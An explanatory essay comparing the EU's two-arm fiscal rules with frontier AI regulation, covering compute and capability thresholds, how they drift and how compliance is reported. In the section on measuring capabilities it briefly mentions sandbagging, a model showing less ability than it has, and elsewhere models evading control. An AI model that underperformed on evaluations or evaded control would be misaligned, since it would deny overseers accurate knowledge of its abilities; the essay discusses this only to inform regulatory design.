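# The EU's Two-Stage Fiscal Rules as a Model for Monitoring Frontier AI Developers and Enforcing Limits on Them

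## The EU's two-stage fiscal rules and the AI limits compared with them

The Stability and Growth Pact is the European Union's set of rules on government deficits and debt. A deficit is the amount by which a government's spending exceeds its revenue in a year, and debt is the total it owes. The Pact has two parts. The preventive arm, based on Article 121 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, is a routine review of every member state's budget plans and results. The corrective arm, based on Article 126 and also called the excessive deficit procedure, is a case against a single state whose deficit or debt is too high, and it can end in fines.

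Rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models are much newer than the EU's fiscal rules, but the people writing them face a problem that European finance ministers have worked on since the 1990s. Both groups have to hold a few powerful actors to agreed limits when those actors supply most of the figures about themselves.

### Why governments that share a currency watch each other

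When a country with its own currency borrows too much, it suffers much of the harm itself. Its currency loses value, its interest rates rise, and its voters notice. These signals are weaker inside the euro area, because one central bank sets interest rates for all the members and there are no exchange rates between them. If investors lose faith in one government's bonds, banks abroad that hold them lose money, investors begin to doubt the next government with high debts, and the other members come under pressure to lend. So when a government spends freely, its own country gets most of the benefit while others bear part of the risk. According to the European Parliament's *The EU framework for fiscal policies*, the sovereign debt crisis exposed these spillovers and led directly to the stricter rules of 2011 to 2013. The Pact covers all 27 EU states, but only those that use the euro can be fined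 under it.

Under the preventive arm, each government writes a plan covering four or five years, or up to seven if it commits to further reforms and investment. The plan centres on the net expenditure path, which limits how fast government spending may grow each year, excluding items such as interest payments. For a state above the Treaty's reference values (3% of GDP for the deficit, 60% for debt), the Commission first proposes a trajectory, which the two sides then negotiate. Each year, the Commission compares actual spending with the path, even for states that have done nothing wrong.

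The corrective arm starts when a state is suspected of breaking the rules. If the suspicion is confirmed, the state gets a deadline for reducing its deficit. The pressure can then increase in steps up to fines, though no state has yet had to pay one for a deficit. Since 2024, a state can be placed in the corrective procedure partly because the other arm's routine review recorded that it had strayed from its spending path.

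The Commission, the EU's executive, gathers and assesses the figures, reports suspected breaches and proposes the next steps. The Council, made up here of the member states' finance ministers, endorses the national plans, decides whether an excessive deficit exists, issues the recommendations and imposes any fine. Independent bodies, including the European Fiscal Board and national fiscal councils, give advice, and the European Parliament can call in both institutions for questions. The split between Commission and Council matters a good deal for any comparison with AI, because it leaves the decisions to ministers who did not make the assessment and who are judging a colleague, and some of them expect to be in the same position later.

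The Pact began in 1997, two years before the euro, with one regulation for each arm. In 2003 the Council declined to advance the cases against France and Germany, and an amendment in 2005 left more room for judgement about a state's economic circumstances. A 2011 reform, part of a package of laws nicknamed the Six Pack, tightened both arms after the debt crisis. In 2013 a separate treaty, the Fiscal Compact, committed its signatories to writing a balanced-budget rule into national law, and a regulation began requiring euro governments to submit their draft budgets to the Commission on a common timetable.

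The latest overhaul, in April 2024, introduced the multi-year national plans and made spending growth the single measure of compliance. It also repealed a rule that required states to cut one twentieth of their debt above the 60% mark every year. In October 2025 the Commission proposed further amendments, partly to bring the older regulation on sanctions into line with the new rules. The EU has rewritten the Pact three times in under thirty years, once after failing to enforce it and once after a crisis it had not prevented. The Pact is therefore a poor model to copy whole, but its history is useful for seeing where such a system can fail.

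### Frontier developers, training compute and capability thresholds

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, through a very large number of arithmetic operations. The total number of these operations is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models deserve attention because models with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

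A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. One example would be the point at which a model can give a layperson expert-level help in making a biological weapon. This ability can't be measured directly, so someone has to decide what test result would count as crossing the threshold, and then test the model.

### The rules in force in December 2026

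The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, which Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said made Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

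California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, the start date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, how they test for them and how they respond to the results. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1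 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

New York's RAISE Act is law but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the final text is close to California's, with the same compute and revenue figures and the same language on frameworks. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and it creates a dedicated office inside the state's financial regulator.

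The companies' own safety frameworks came before the state laws. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments on safety testing, and the California State Senate press release on SB 53 presented the bill as codifying them. A large developer that breaks its own published framework now violates California law, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

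No federal statute overrides any of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the federal attempts so far: a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a White House legislative framework in March 2026, and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission in July. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were still regulating AI.

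Congress has so far produced only bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft. The FRONTIER Act followed in July and would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding obligations in the areas it covers. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants the federal rules to serve as a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. The choice matters particularly for California, because its SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it.

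### Triggers, limits and capability levels

The term "AI limits" is often used for rules that work quite differently. The 10^26 compute threshold in SB 53 is a trigger. A developer may cross it at any time, but must then publish and report certain information. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The EU's 10^25 threshold also triggers duties, which are more demanding. The AI Act does let the Commission ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a particular model, but the Commission decides this case by case, and the compute threshold does not determine the decision.

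New York came close to having a limit, meaning a line that nobody may cross. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) singled out this clause as a main difference from California's approach. The final text, which the New York State Senate has published, repeals that version and contains no such ban. It instead prohibits developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact persons, and failing to file one can cost a large developer $1,000 a day.

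Capability thresholds in company frameworks are conditional limits. A model may reach the threshold if the required safeguards are in place by then; otherwise the developer must hold back. SB 53 gives these limits legal force indirectly, by penalising a company that departs from its own framework. But the company chooses the threshold and can change it later, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

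The Pact's 3% deficit figure is both a trigger and a limit. A deficit above it leads the Commission to write a report, and the Council uses it to judge whether a member state has met its Treaty obligation to avoid excessive deficits, with allowances for exceptional and temporary overshoots. A government cannot change the figure, which is set in a protocol to the Treaties. It drafts its own spending path, as a developer drafts its own framework, but the Council must endorse the path, whereas no public authority has to endorse a framework under SB 53. Any lesson from the Pact about enforcing limits on AI therefore concerns rules that mostly do not exist yet, though its lessons about reporting and review can apply to existing laws.

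### The case for comparing, and the first doubts

Almost no published work seems to compare the Pact with AI regulation. The closest comparison uses a different European system, the EU's carbon market. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an essay published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, Christoph proposes a true limit, a cap on the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits. A developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. Christoph argues partly for patience, because the carbon market issued too many permits at first and its prices crashed, yet covered emissions have since fallen by roughly 47%, after regulators tightened the cap. A market may suit AI poorly, though, since Christoph also observes that frontier development is concentrated in a handful of firms, and trading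 among so few would be thin. The Pact, which covers 27 member states, was at least designed for a small group from the start.

The two systems have more in common than numerical limits. Both exist because one actor's choices can hurt people who had no say in them, and both depend on figures that the supervised party produces. In both, the supervisor also needs options between a mild warning and a full confrontation. SB 53 offers few. The attorney general can sue or not sue, and the maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large. The corrective arm of the EU rules has a series of steps before a country has to pay anything, and its record can help show whether those steps work.

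The comparison is imperfect because states differ from companies. A state cannot close down or move its headquarters, and no regulator can order it to stop operating, which largely explains why the Pact relies on deadlines and publicity. Courts can order companies to do many things, and AI developers do not sit on a council that votes on their own cases. Some of the Pact's weaknesses come from its members' sovereignty and need not carry over. But a euro government that monitors its neighbour's budget is protecting itself. Rival developers have commercial reasons to watch each other, but most of the people exposed to a catastrophe are outside the industry, so peer pressure is probably less effective.

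Deficits are also easier to measure than capabilities. Statisticians add up a deficit from records of money, under a definition common to all member states. A capability appears only when somebody tests for it, and the result depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. The model or its developer may also show less ability than the model has, which researchers call sandbagging. Training compute is much closer to a deficit, since data centres already log and bill it. Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm", but a deficit is also a proxy. One year at 4% of GDP does not ruin a country, and the figure stands in for the risk that debt becomes unmanageable. Governments still use the two fiscal ratios they agreed at Maastricht in the early 1990s. California's lawmakers did not expect their compute threshold to last that long, so SB 53 requires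 a state department to review the definition of a frontier model every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027.

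## The numbers that trigger scrutiny

### How 3% and 60% fit together

The Pact's two reference values look like separate limits, but a short piece of arithmetic links them. Let b be a government's debt as a share of GDP, d its deficit for the year as a share of GDP, and g the growth rate of nominal GDP, which is real growth plus inflation. Each year the deficit adds d to the debt ratio. GDP also grows, so the existing debt shrinks relative to the economy by roughly g × b. Therefore:

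change in b = d − g × b

The ratio stops changing when the two terms are equal, at b = d/g. A constant deficit of 3% with growth of 5% gives a ratio of 0.03/0.05, or 60%. According to *Maastricht values* (Buti and Gaspar, 2021), 5% growth was a reasonable assumption when governments negotiated the Treaty, because it combined real growth of about 3% with inflation of just under 2%.

The starting level of debt affects only how long the debt ratio takes to approach 60%. If a state starts at 100% of GDP with the same deficit and growth, its ratio falls by two points in the first year. That is one twentieth of the gap between 100% and 60%, the same fraction required by the debt rule repealed in 2024.

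With growth of 3%, the same 3% deficit leads to debt of 100% of GDP. A state that begins at exactly 60% and runs a deficit of exactly 3% respects both reference values, yet its debt rises by 1.2 points in the first year and keeps rising for decades. To stay at 60%, it would have to hold its deficit to 1.8%, which is why Marinheiro asked on the blog of Portugal's fiscal council, *Are 2% the new 3%?* Buti and Gaspar put recent nominal growth in the twelve countries that negotiated the Treaty at around 3%, and their debt at about 100% of GDP. The two reference values were consistent only at a particular growth rate, which the negotiators did not write into the Treaty.

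The numbers also had little justification to begin with. The 60% figure was close to the average debt of the twelve countries at the time. French finance officials had come up with the 3% figure in 1981, when France's deficit was about 2.6% and a target of 2% would have been politically too harsh. Buiter, in *Should We Worry About the Fiscal Numerology of Maastricht?*, called both values arbitrary, and Buti and Gaspar agree that neither has a solid basis in theory or evidence. They defend the values as a way to identify "gross errors" and give the public a clear standard to hold governments to. A rough number can do that for a while, but the same debt can become much easier or harder to carry. In 1980, Italy paid interest worth 4.4% of GDP on a debt of 56% of GDP. Forty years later, it was expected to pay only 3.5% on a debt of about 155%.

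### What happens near a sharp line

On 22 September 2026 Italy's statistics office confirmed that the country's 2025 deficit was 3.1% of GDP. Euractiv's *L'Italie reste prisonnière du carcan budgétaire de l'UE* (2026) reports that a figure below 3% would have allowed Brussels to end the excessive deficit procedure against Italy. The procedure stays open, and the finance minister now hopes Italy will leave it in 2027. The Commission forecasts a deficit of 2.9% in both 2026 and 2027.

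A deficit of 3.1% of GDP differs little in economic terms from one of 2.9%. The gap adds 0.2 points to Italy's debt of 138.9% of GDP, and small changes in growth matter more. The 3% deficit limit still affected what Italy did, for better or worse. According to Euractiv, the government chose not to use an exemption for defence spending in 2025 because it feared staying longer in the excessive deficit procedure.

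In *Bunching at 3 Percent*, Caselli and Wingender (2018) tried to measure that force by estimating how government balances in EU members and candidates would have looked from 1970 to 2017 without the 3% rule. Countries that adopt a deficit rule may be thriftier or richer to start with, so simply comparing them with other countries wouldn't isolate the rule's effect. They therefore first estimated how likely each country was to adopt the rule in a given year, based on its past deficits and debt, income, inflation, age structure, politics and trade. They then gave more weight to the observations without the rule that most resembled those of adopters, and compared the full distribution of balances in the two groups.

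Under the rule, budget balances clustered between a deficit of 4.3% of GDP and a surplus of 3.3%. The share of observations in this band was almost 20 percentage points higher than in the reweighted comparison group. Countries that would otherwise have had larger deficits accounted for 86% of the increase, and countries that would have had larger surpluses accounted for the rest. The average balance improved by 1.5% of GDP. At the fifth percentile, among the worst deficits, it improved by 3.1%, so the rule seems to have restrained governments that were breaking it. Balances at the 95th percentile were 1.2% of GDP lower, though Caselli and Wingender describe the effect on strong performers as small and not statistically significant.

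The band is more than seven points wide, so this is a weaker finding than governments crowding just under 3% would be. Caselli and Wingender also have to assume that, after controlling for other factors, EU membership affected deficits only through the rule. That is hard to check because many countries adopted the rule the year they joined. Still, the study gives some reason to think that a visible number can change behaviour even when enforcement is poor.

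That finding does not carry over directly to AI. The Pact is meant to reduce deficits, so a government that cuts its deficit towards 3% has done something useful. But a developer that shrinks a training run slightly to stay below a compute threshold avoids some duties and still builds almost the same model.

### Calculating training compute

Before a run begins, its compute can be estimated with a simple formula:

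C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The factor of 6 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out how the parameters should change.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 140 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Training would take about 6 × (1.4 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13), or 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just over the EU's threshold. If the developer drops 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the data, the total falls to 9.996 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk no longer applies. As with Italy's tenth of a point, a small difference determines which side of the threshold the model falls on.

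The other method is to count chips and hours. One Nvidia A100 processor running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so a run of 10^25 would take about 53,000 of them a week. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the computing costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price and leaving out staff and earlier experiments.

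California's threshold of 10^26 is ten times the EU's. A provider whose model crosses the EU's threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on other criteria, such as its data and number of users. SB 53 allows no exceptions in either direction. Both laws count computation beyond the original training run. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic data, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

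### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made what is probably the most careful argument for these thresholds. They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities with greater potential for harm. Compute is also easy to calculate, even in advance, and cloud companies can confirm it without seeing a developer's code or data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

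Heim and Koessler treat compute as a crude measure of risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk, but each link is loose, and the whole chain is looser still. They conclude that crossing a compute threshold should trigger only cheap and reversible duties, namely notifying the authorities and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this with environmental regulation in the United States, where a certain concentration of a contaminant leads to a fuller risk assessment. Similarly, a deficit above the Pact's figure leads first to a Commission report.

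*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reaches much the same view and treats the threshold as a trigger that needs a way to be updated. The first American example was a 2023 executive order that required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, before the threshold needed updating.

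### How quickly the compute line drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers 231 models and finds that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years. A threshold still set at 10^25 would then miss models well above the ability it originally marked.

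More recent estimates disagree about the speed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses a different method, based on the falling cost of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware, and arrives at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites both results alongside a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a far higher figure. It tracks the least compute that any model released between 2023 and 2025 needed to reach each level of ability, and finds that this fell by between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method.

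| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

*Each row starts from an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today.*

The bottom right figure amounts to less than two days' work for a single A100, which is hard to believe, so nobody should extend the highest rate over three years. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's estimate includes improvements made after the main training run, and it tracks how little compute later developers need to match an ability that someone else has already reached. It also omits many proprietary models because good compute figures for them are lacking. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author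 accepts this as a weakness but expects it to make the result too low. The author's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, and the width of that interval is probably the most useful thing for a regulator to know.

The rate of efficiency gains may also differ between developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. If much of the gain appears only at large scale, small developers benefit less than the headline rate implies, and a single correction to the threshold would be wrong for some developers.

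Simply lowering the threshold each year would create a different problem. Heim and Koessler note that the compute used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and that hardware keeps getting cheaper. A fixed threshold therefore covers more companies over time, including some whose models have turned out to be fairly harmless. Better knowledge of those models is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so the same threshold can be too low for some models and too high for others.

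### Getting the ability without the training run

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large first run. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and that repeating the count for every modified version would be impractical. They knew that later improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but expected pre-training to stay decisive. Later developments have weakened the case for their recommendation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists findings that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. It also lists findings that reasoning models were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The EU's broader count is better suited to this shift toward post-training. But neither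 count includes the compute a model uses to answer questions, and reasoning models do better partly because they use more of it on each question.

A developer can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of another developer's larger one. The smaller model picks up some of the larger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The EU's count seems to include the computation that produces those outputs, but not the much larger amount used to train the original model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with little compute can stay competitive this way. It notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average,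 according to Epoch AI's capability index. It isn't clear how much of this is due to distillation.

Developers can avoid the threshold more deliberately by splitting a run. One company might train a model to just below the threshold and sell it to another that continues the training, or a developer might build several specialist models that work together. Counting compute cumulatively deals with a single company that trains in stages, but it works less well when different companies own the model at each stage. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have addressed this for models already covered. Fine-tuning one with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, with its own duties.

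These objections are strongest against using compute as a permanent limit. Compute works better as an early warning, because new abilities have tended to appear first in the largest training runs. A threshold that covers the first company to reach a dangerous ability gives a government some time before cheaper models match it, though with a lag of four months that may not be much time.

### How developers word capability thresholds

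A capability threshold avoids the drift because it describes the dangerous ability itself, so it stays the same even if the ability comes to need less compute. Developers usually define it by what a model would enable a person to do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" level for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had a similar threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. Another of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

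These sentences come much closer to what people fear than a count of operations does, but they are full of words that somebody has to interpret, such as "meaningful" help. Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that resemble parts of the job, compare people who have the model with people who don't, and then argue about what the difference implies. They also can't test a model until it exists, whereas its compute is known at the planning stage, which is why Heim and Koessler would put capability tests second. They add that benchmarks go out of date quickly, and that a developer could adjust a model's score on one without changing its real abilities much. Errors in measuring either compute or capabilities make all this harder.

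### Fixed rules or judgement by standards

Lawyers would call a capability threshold of this kind a standard, and economists have long argued about whether the EU should use standards for deficits. Blanchard, Leandro and Zettelmeyer (2020), in *Redesigning EU fiscal rules*, explain the distinction using speed limits. A limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because its content is fixed in advance, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard, and a court decides what it means in a dispute. EU law already contains both. Article 126 starts with the standard that states must avoid excessive deficits, and numbers then make it specific. The AI Act has the same structure, with "high impact capabilities" as the standard and 10^25 as the number.

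Blanchard and colleagues want to drop the fiscal numbers because they conclude that even a very complicated rule would be too strict in some years and too loose in others. If the interest rate r is higher than the growth rate g, the highest sustainable debt is roughly s/(r − g), where s is the largest primary surplus a country can sustain (revenue minus spending before interest, as a share of GDP). With a maximum surplus of 3% and a gap of three points between interest and growth, the limit is 100% of GDP. If the gap narrows to one and a half points, the limit doubles. If the interest rate falls below the growth rate, a constant primary deficit no longer makes the debt ratio grow without limit, though the ratio may settle at a high level. The largest sustainable surplus depends on politics as well as economics, and nobody knows it in advance.

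In its place, the Commission would simulate many possible paths for a country's debt. If the risk that the debt was unsustainable was low, perhaps 5% or less, the country would meet the standard. Otherwise it would have to adjust, at a pace that took account of the state of its economy. Blanchard and colleagues insist that someone independent settle disputes, preferably the European Court of Justice or a specialised chamber of it. The Maastricht negotiators had paired fixed numerical limits with a lenient political procedure, and keeping that procedure under a less precise standard might restrain nobody.

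They respond to three complaints they expected about the court. The first is that cases take too long, and they reply that a specialised chamber could decide within months. The second is that judges would overrule parliaments, but the Court already does so on state aid and the single market, under laws that elected bodies approved. The third is that the Commission would be too timid to bring cases, but it opened 202 new ones on the single market in 2018 alone.

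Critics object to the proposal for different reasons. The European Fiscal Board (2021) preferred to keep clear, recognisable values and called the 3% threshold a useful backstop. Kopits (2023), in *EU Fiscal Rules*, pointed out that states that kept their deficits within 3% had grown faster and more steadily than those that did not, though it may simply be easier to stay within 3% when growth is good. IPS Journal's *Breathing in new life into the European fiscal monster* accepts debt sustainability as the right focus, but argues that the Commission, as a politically responsible body, should make the decisions. Wilkinson, Dani and colleagues (2021), in *What Blanchard gets wrong*, object to the whole managerial approach and want democratic politics at the centre.

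Another objection is that expert judgement is only as good as what the experts believe at the time. In 2020 Blanchard and colleagues expected interest rates to remain extremely low for a long time, and Italy could borrow for ten years at about 1%. By September 2026 it was paying around 4.3%. Under their method, the Commission would have rerun the simulations and picked up the change. But a government that had borrowed more in the meantime because of a reassuring forecast would still have the debt.

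Blanchard and colleagues cite legal scholarship that favours standards when the authorities lack the information to write good rules. This describes frontier AI better than public finance, where economists have decades of data, so the argument for standards is stronger for AI in this respect. It is weaker in another, because their proposal needs an independent body that can reach a judgement and enforce it. Under SB 53, the developer writes the capability threshold and also decides whether its own model has reached it, which is close to the combination they warned against. Until such a body exists for AI, there is a good case for using a fixed compute number to bring a company under supervision and leaving what happens next to judgement. The number can be crude as long as crossing it places little burden on the company, but proposals to cap training compute outright would need much stronger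 justification.

### Who can change the numbers

Under Article 126, the Council can replace the protocol that contains the fiscal reference values only by a unanimous vote, after consulting the European Parliament and the European Central Bank. Any one of 27 governments can therefore block a change, and the 3% and 60% values have stayed the same through every reform of the Pact. Blanchard and colleagues' plan would require changes to the Treaty itself.

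The AI Act makes revision much easier. It instructs the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold as technology develops, through a delegated act. The Commission adopts such an act by itself, and it takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. Heim and Koessler read the Act as requiring these updates, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep changing. California is in between, since its legislature has to pass any change that the yearly review recommends.

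Governments have less to gain from lobbying against a number that is hard to change, and the Maastricht values could remain useful because economic conditions changed slowly, with nominal growth taking decades to fall from 5% to 3%. A compute threshold loses more of its meaning in a single year, even on the lowest of the recent estimates, so it needs the easier amendment procedure. The drawback is that companies will lobby the Commission each time it reconsiders the figure, and the industry will always press for a higher threshold, with no comparable lobby for a lower one.

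## Routine reporting and the running record of deviations

A threshold such as 3% of GDP or 10^25 FLOP determines which governments or developers get extra attention. The yearly round of plans, reports and comparisons that follows makes up most of the Pact's preventive arm. AI developers now file reports too, but no authority seems to publish a running record of how far each has deviated from its commitments.

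### From the Commission's guidance to a spending limit

Under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's regulation *on the effective coordination of economic policies and on multilateral budgetary surveillance* (2024), the Commission sends a government its economic forecast and its projection of the public debt by 15 January of the year in which the national plan is due. For a state above either of the Treaty's reference values, the Commission adds a reference trajectory, its own calculation of how fast spending could grow over the next four years. The Commission has to include the spreadsheets so that the finance ministry can reproduce the figures. A state below both values can ask for a simpler technical note.

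The Commission has limited freedom in setting the trajectory. By the end of the period, debt must be on a plausibly downward path or stay below 60% of GDP, and the deficit must be below 3%. Debt must also fall by an average of at least one point of GDP a year while it is above 90%, and by half a point while it is between 60% and 90%. Tightening continues until the deficit, adjusted for booms and slumps, is 1.5 points below the 3% limit.

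The government then discusses its plan with the Commission's staff, submits it by 30 April and publishes it at the same time. The government may propose faster spending growth than the trajectory allows if it gives "sound and data-driven economic arguments" for the difference. The Commission has six weeks to assess the plan. The Council normally takes up to six more weeks to adopt the recommendation that sets the net expenditure path.

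If the Council finds the plan inadequate, it asks for a new one. A government that sends nothing within a month, or sends another inadequate plan, must normally follow the Commission's trajectory, so it can't escape a limit by failing to submit an adequate plan. SB 53 has no such fallback when a developer's framework is weak.

It is also harder to revise a plan in the EU than a framework in California, where a developer only has to publish a justification. An EU government can ask to revise its plan if objective circumstances prevent it from carrying the plan out, and a newly appointed government can submit its own. But the new trajectory may not postpone the fiscal effort to later years or, as a rule, reduce it overall.

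Once the path is in place, each government publishes a progress report by 30 April every year. The Council of the European Union's *Specifications on the Implementation of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025) calls these reports "fundamentally backward-looking, administrative and factual documents". Euro-area governments also send the Commission their draft budgets each autumn, while their parliaments can still change them. The Commission publishes an opinion on each draft, based on its own forecast, and repeats the assessment in spring using the past year's actual figures.

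### Why the EU measures net expenditure

Net expenditure is total government spending minus items that a government doesn't control or that reflect little of its choices. The Commission leaves out interest, EU-funded spending, national contributions to EU programmes, one-off items, and the part of unemployment benefits due to the economic cycle.

It also subtracts discretionary revenue measures, the revenue effects of deliberate tax changes. If a parliament raises taxes by €1 billion a year, the government can spend €1 billion more without exceeding its path. If parliament cuts taxes instead, the room for spending shrinks by the amount of the cut. Without this correction, a government could respect its spending limit and still increase the deficit through tax cuts.

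Before 2024 the Commission relied heavily on the structural balance, which is the budget balance after removing one-off items and the effects of the cycle:

structural balance = actual balance − ε × output gap − one-offs

The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce at normal capacity. The factor ε (epsilon) is the effect of that gap on the budget, roughly 0.5 for a typical EU state. Economists can only estimate normal capacity, and they often revise the estimate years later. A country with a deficit of 3% and an output gap of −2% has a structural deficit of 2%. If economists later decide that the gap was only −1%, the structural deficit becomes 2.5%, although the government has done nothing different. Half a point is also the minimum yearly improvement the Pact requires of a state with an excessive deficit, so one such revision can erase a year's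 measured improvement.

Net expenditure avoids most of this. As the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the Economic Governance Review* explains, a government whose tax revenue falls in a slowdown doesn't have to cut spending to make up for it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, validates the figures for total spending and interest, but the Commission still has to estimate how much each tax change brings in and how much unemployment is cyclical. In the guidance, the Commission also still uses the structural balance to calculate how much a state needs to adjust.

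The reform mostly moved the guesswork to the stage where the EU sets the limit, and it simplified the yearly check. AI regulators could similarly have experts argue about uncertain risks when a developer writes its framework, then limit the routine check to facts that are easier to establish, such as whether the developer ran the tests it had listed and reported on time. The drawback is that a state or developer can pass such a check without achieving what the check is for. A state's debt can rise while it stays on its path, and a developer can run every listed test and still miss a dangerous ability.

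### The control account, step by step

The Commission compares actual growth in net expenditure with the permitted rate and enters the difference in each state's control account. An overshoot is a debit and an undershoot is a credit. The calculation, slightly simplified, is:

annual balance = (actual growth − permitted growth) × last year's net expenditure ÷ this year's GDP

Suppose a country's net expenditure equals 45% of GDP and grows by 3.8%, while its path allows 3.0%. The overshoot is 0.8% of 45%, or 0.36% of GDP. If GDP has also grown by 4%, measuring the overshoot against the new GDP lowers the debit to about 0.35%. Both figures exceed the yearly limit of 0.3%.

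A cumulative limit of 0.6% of GDP also applies, which a government can breach by overspending a little each year. The table shows a country that starts with a GDP of €1,000 billion and net expenditure of €450 billion. Its GDP grows by 4% a year and its net expenditure by 3.5%, although the permitted rate for net expenditure is 3.0%.

| Year | Overshoot (€ billion) | Debit for the year (% of GDP) | Running total (% of GDP) |
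|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

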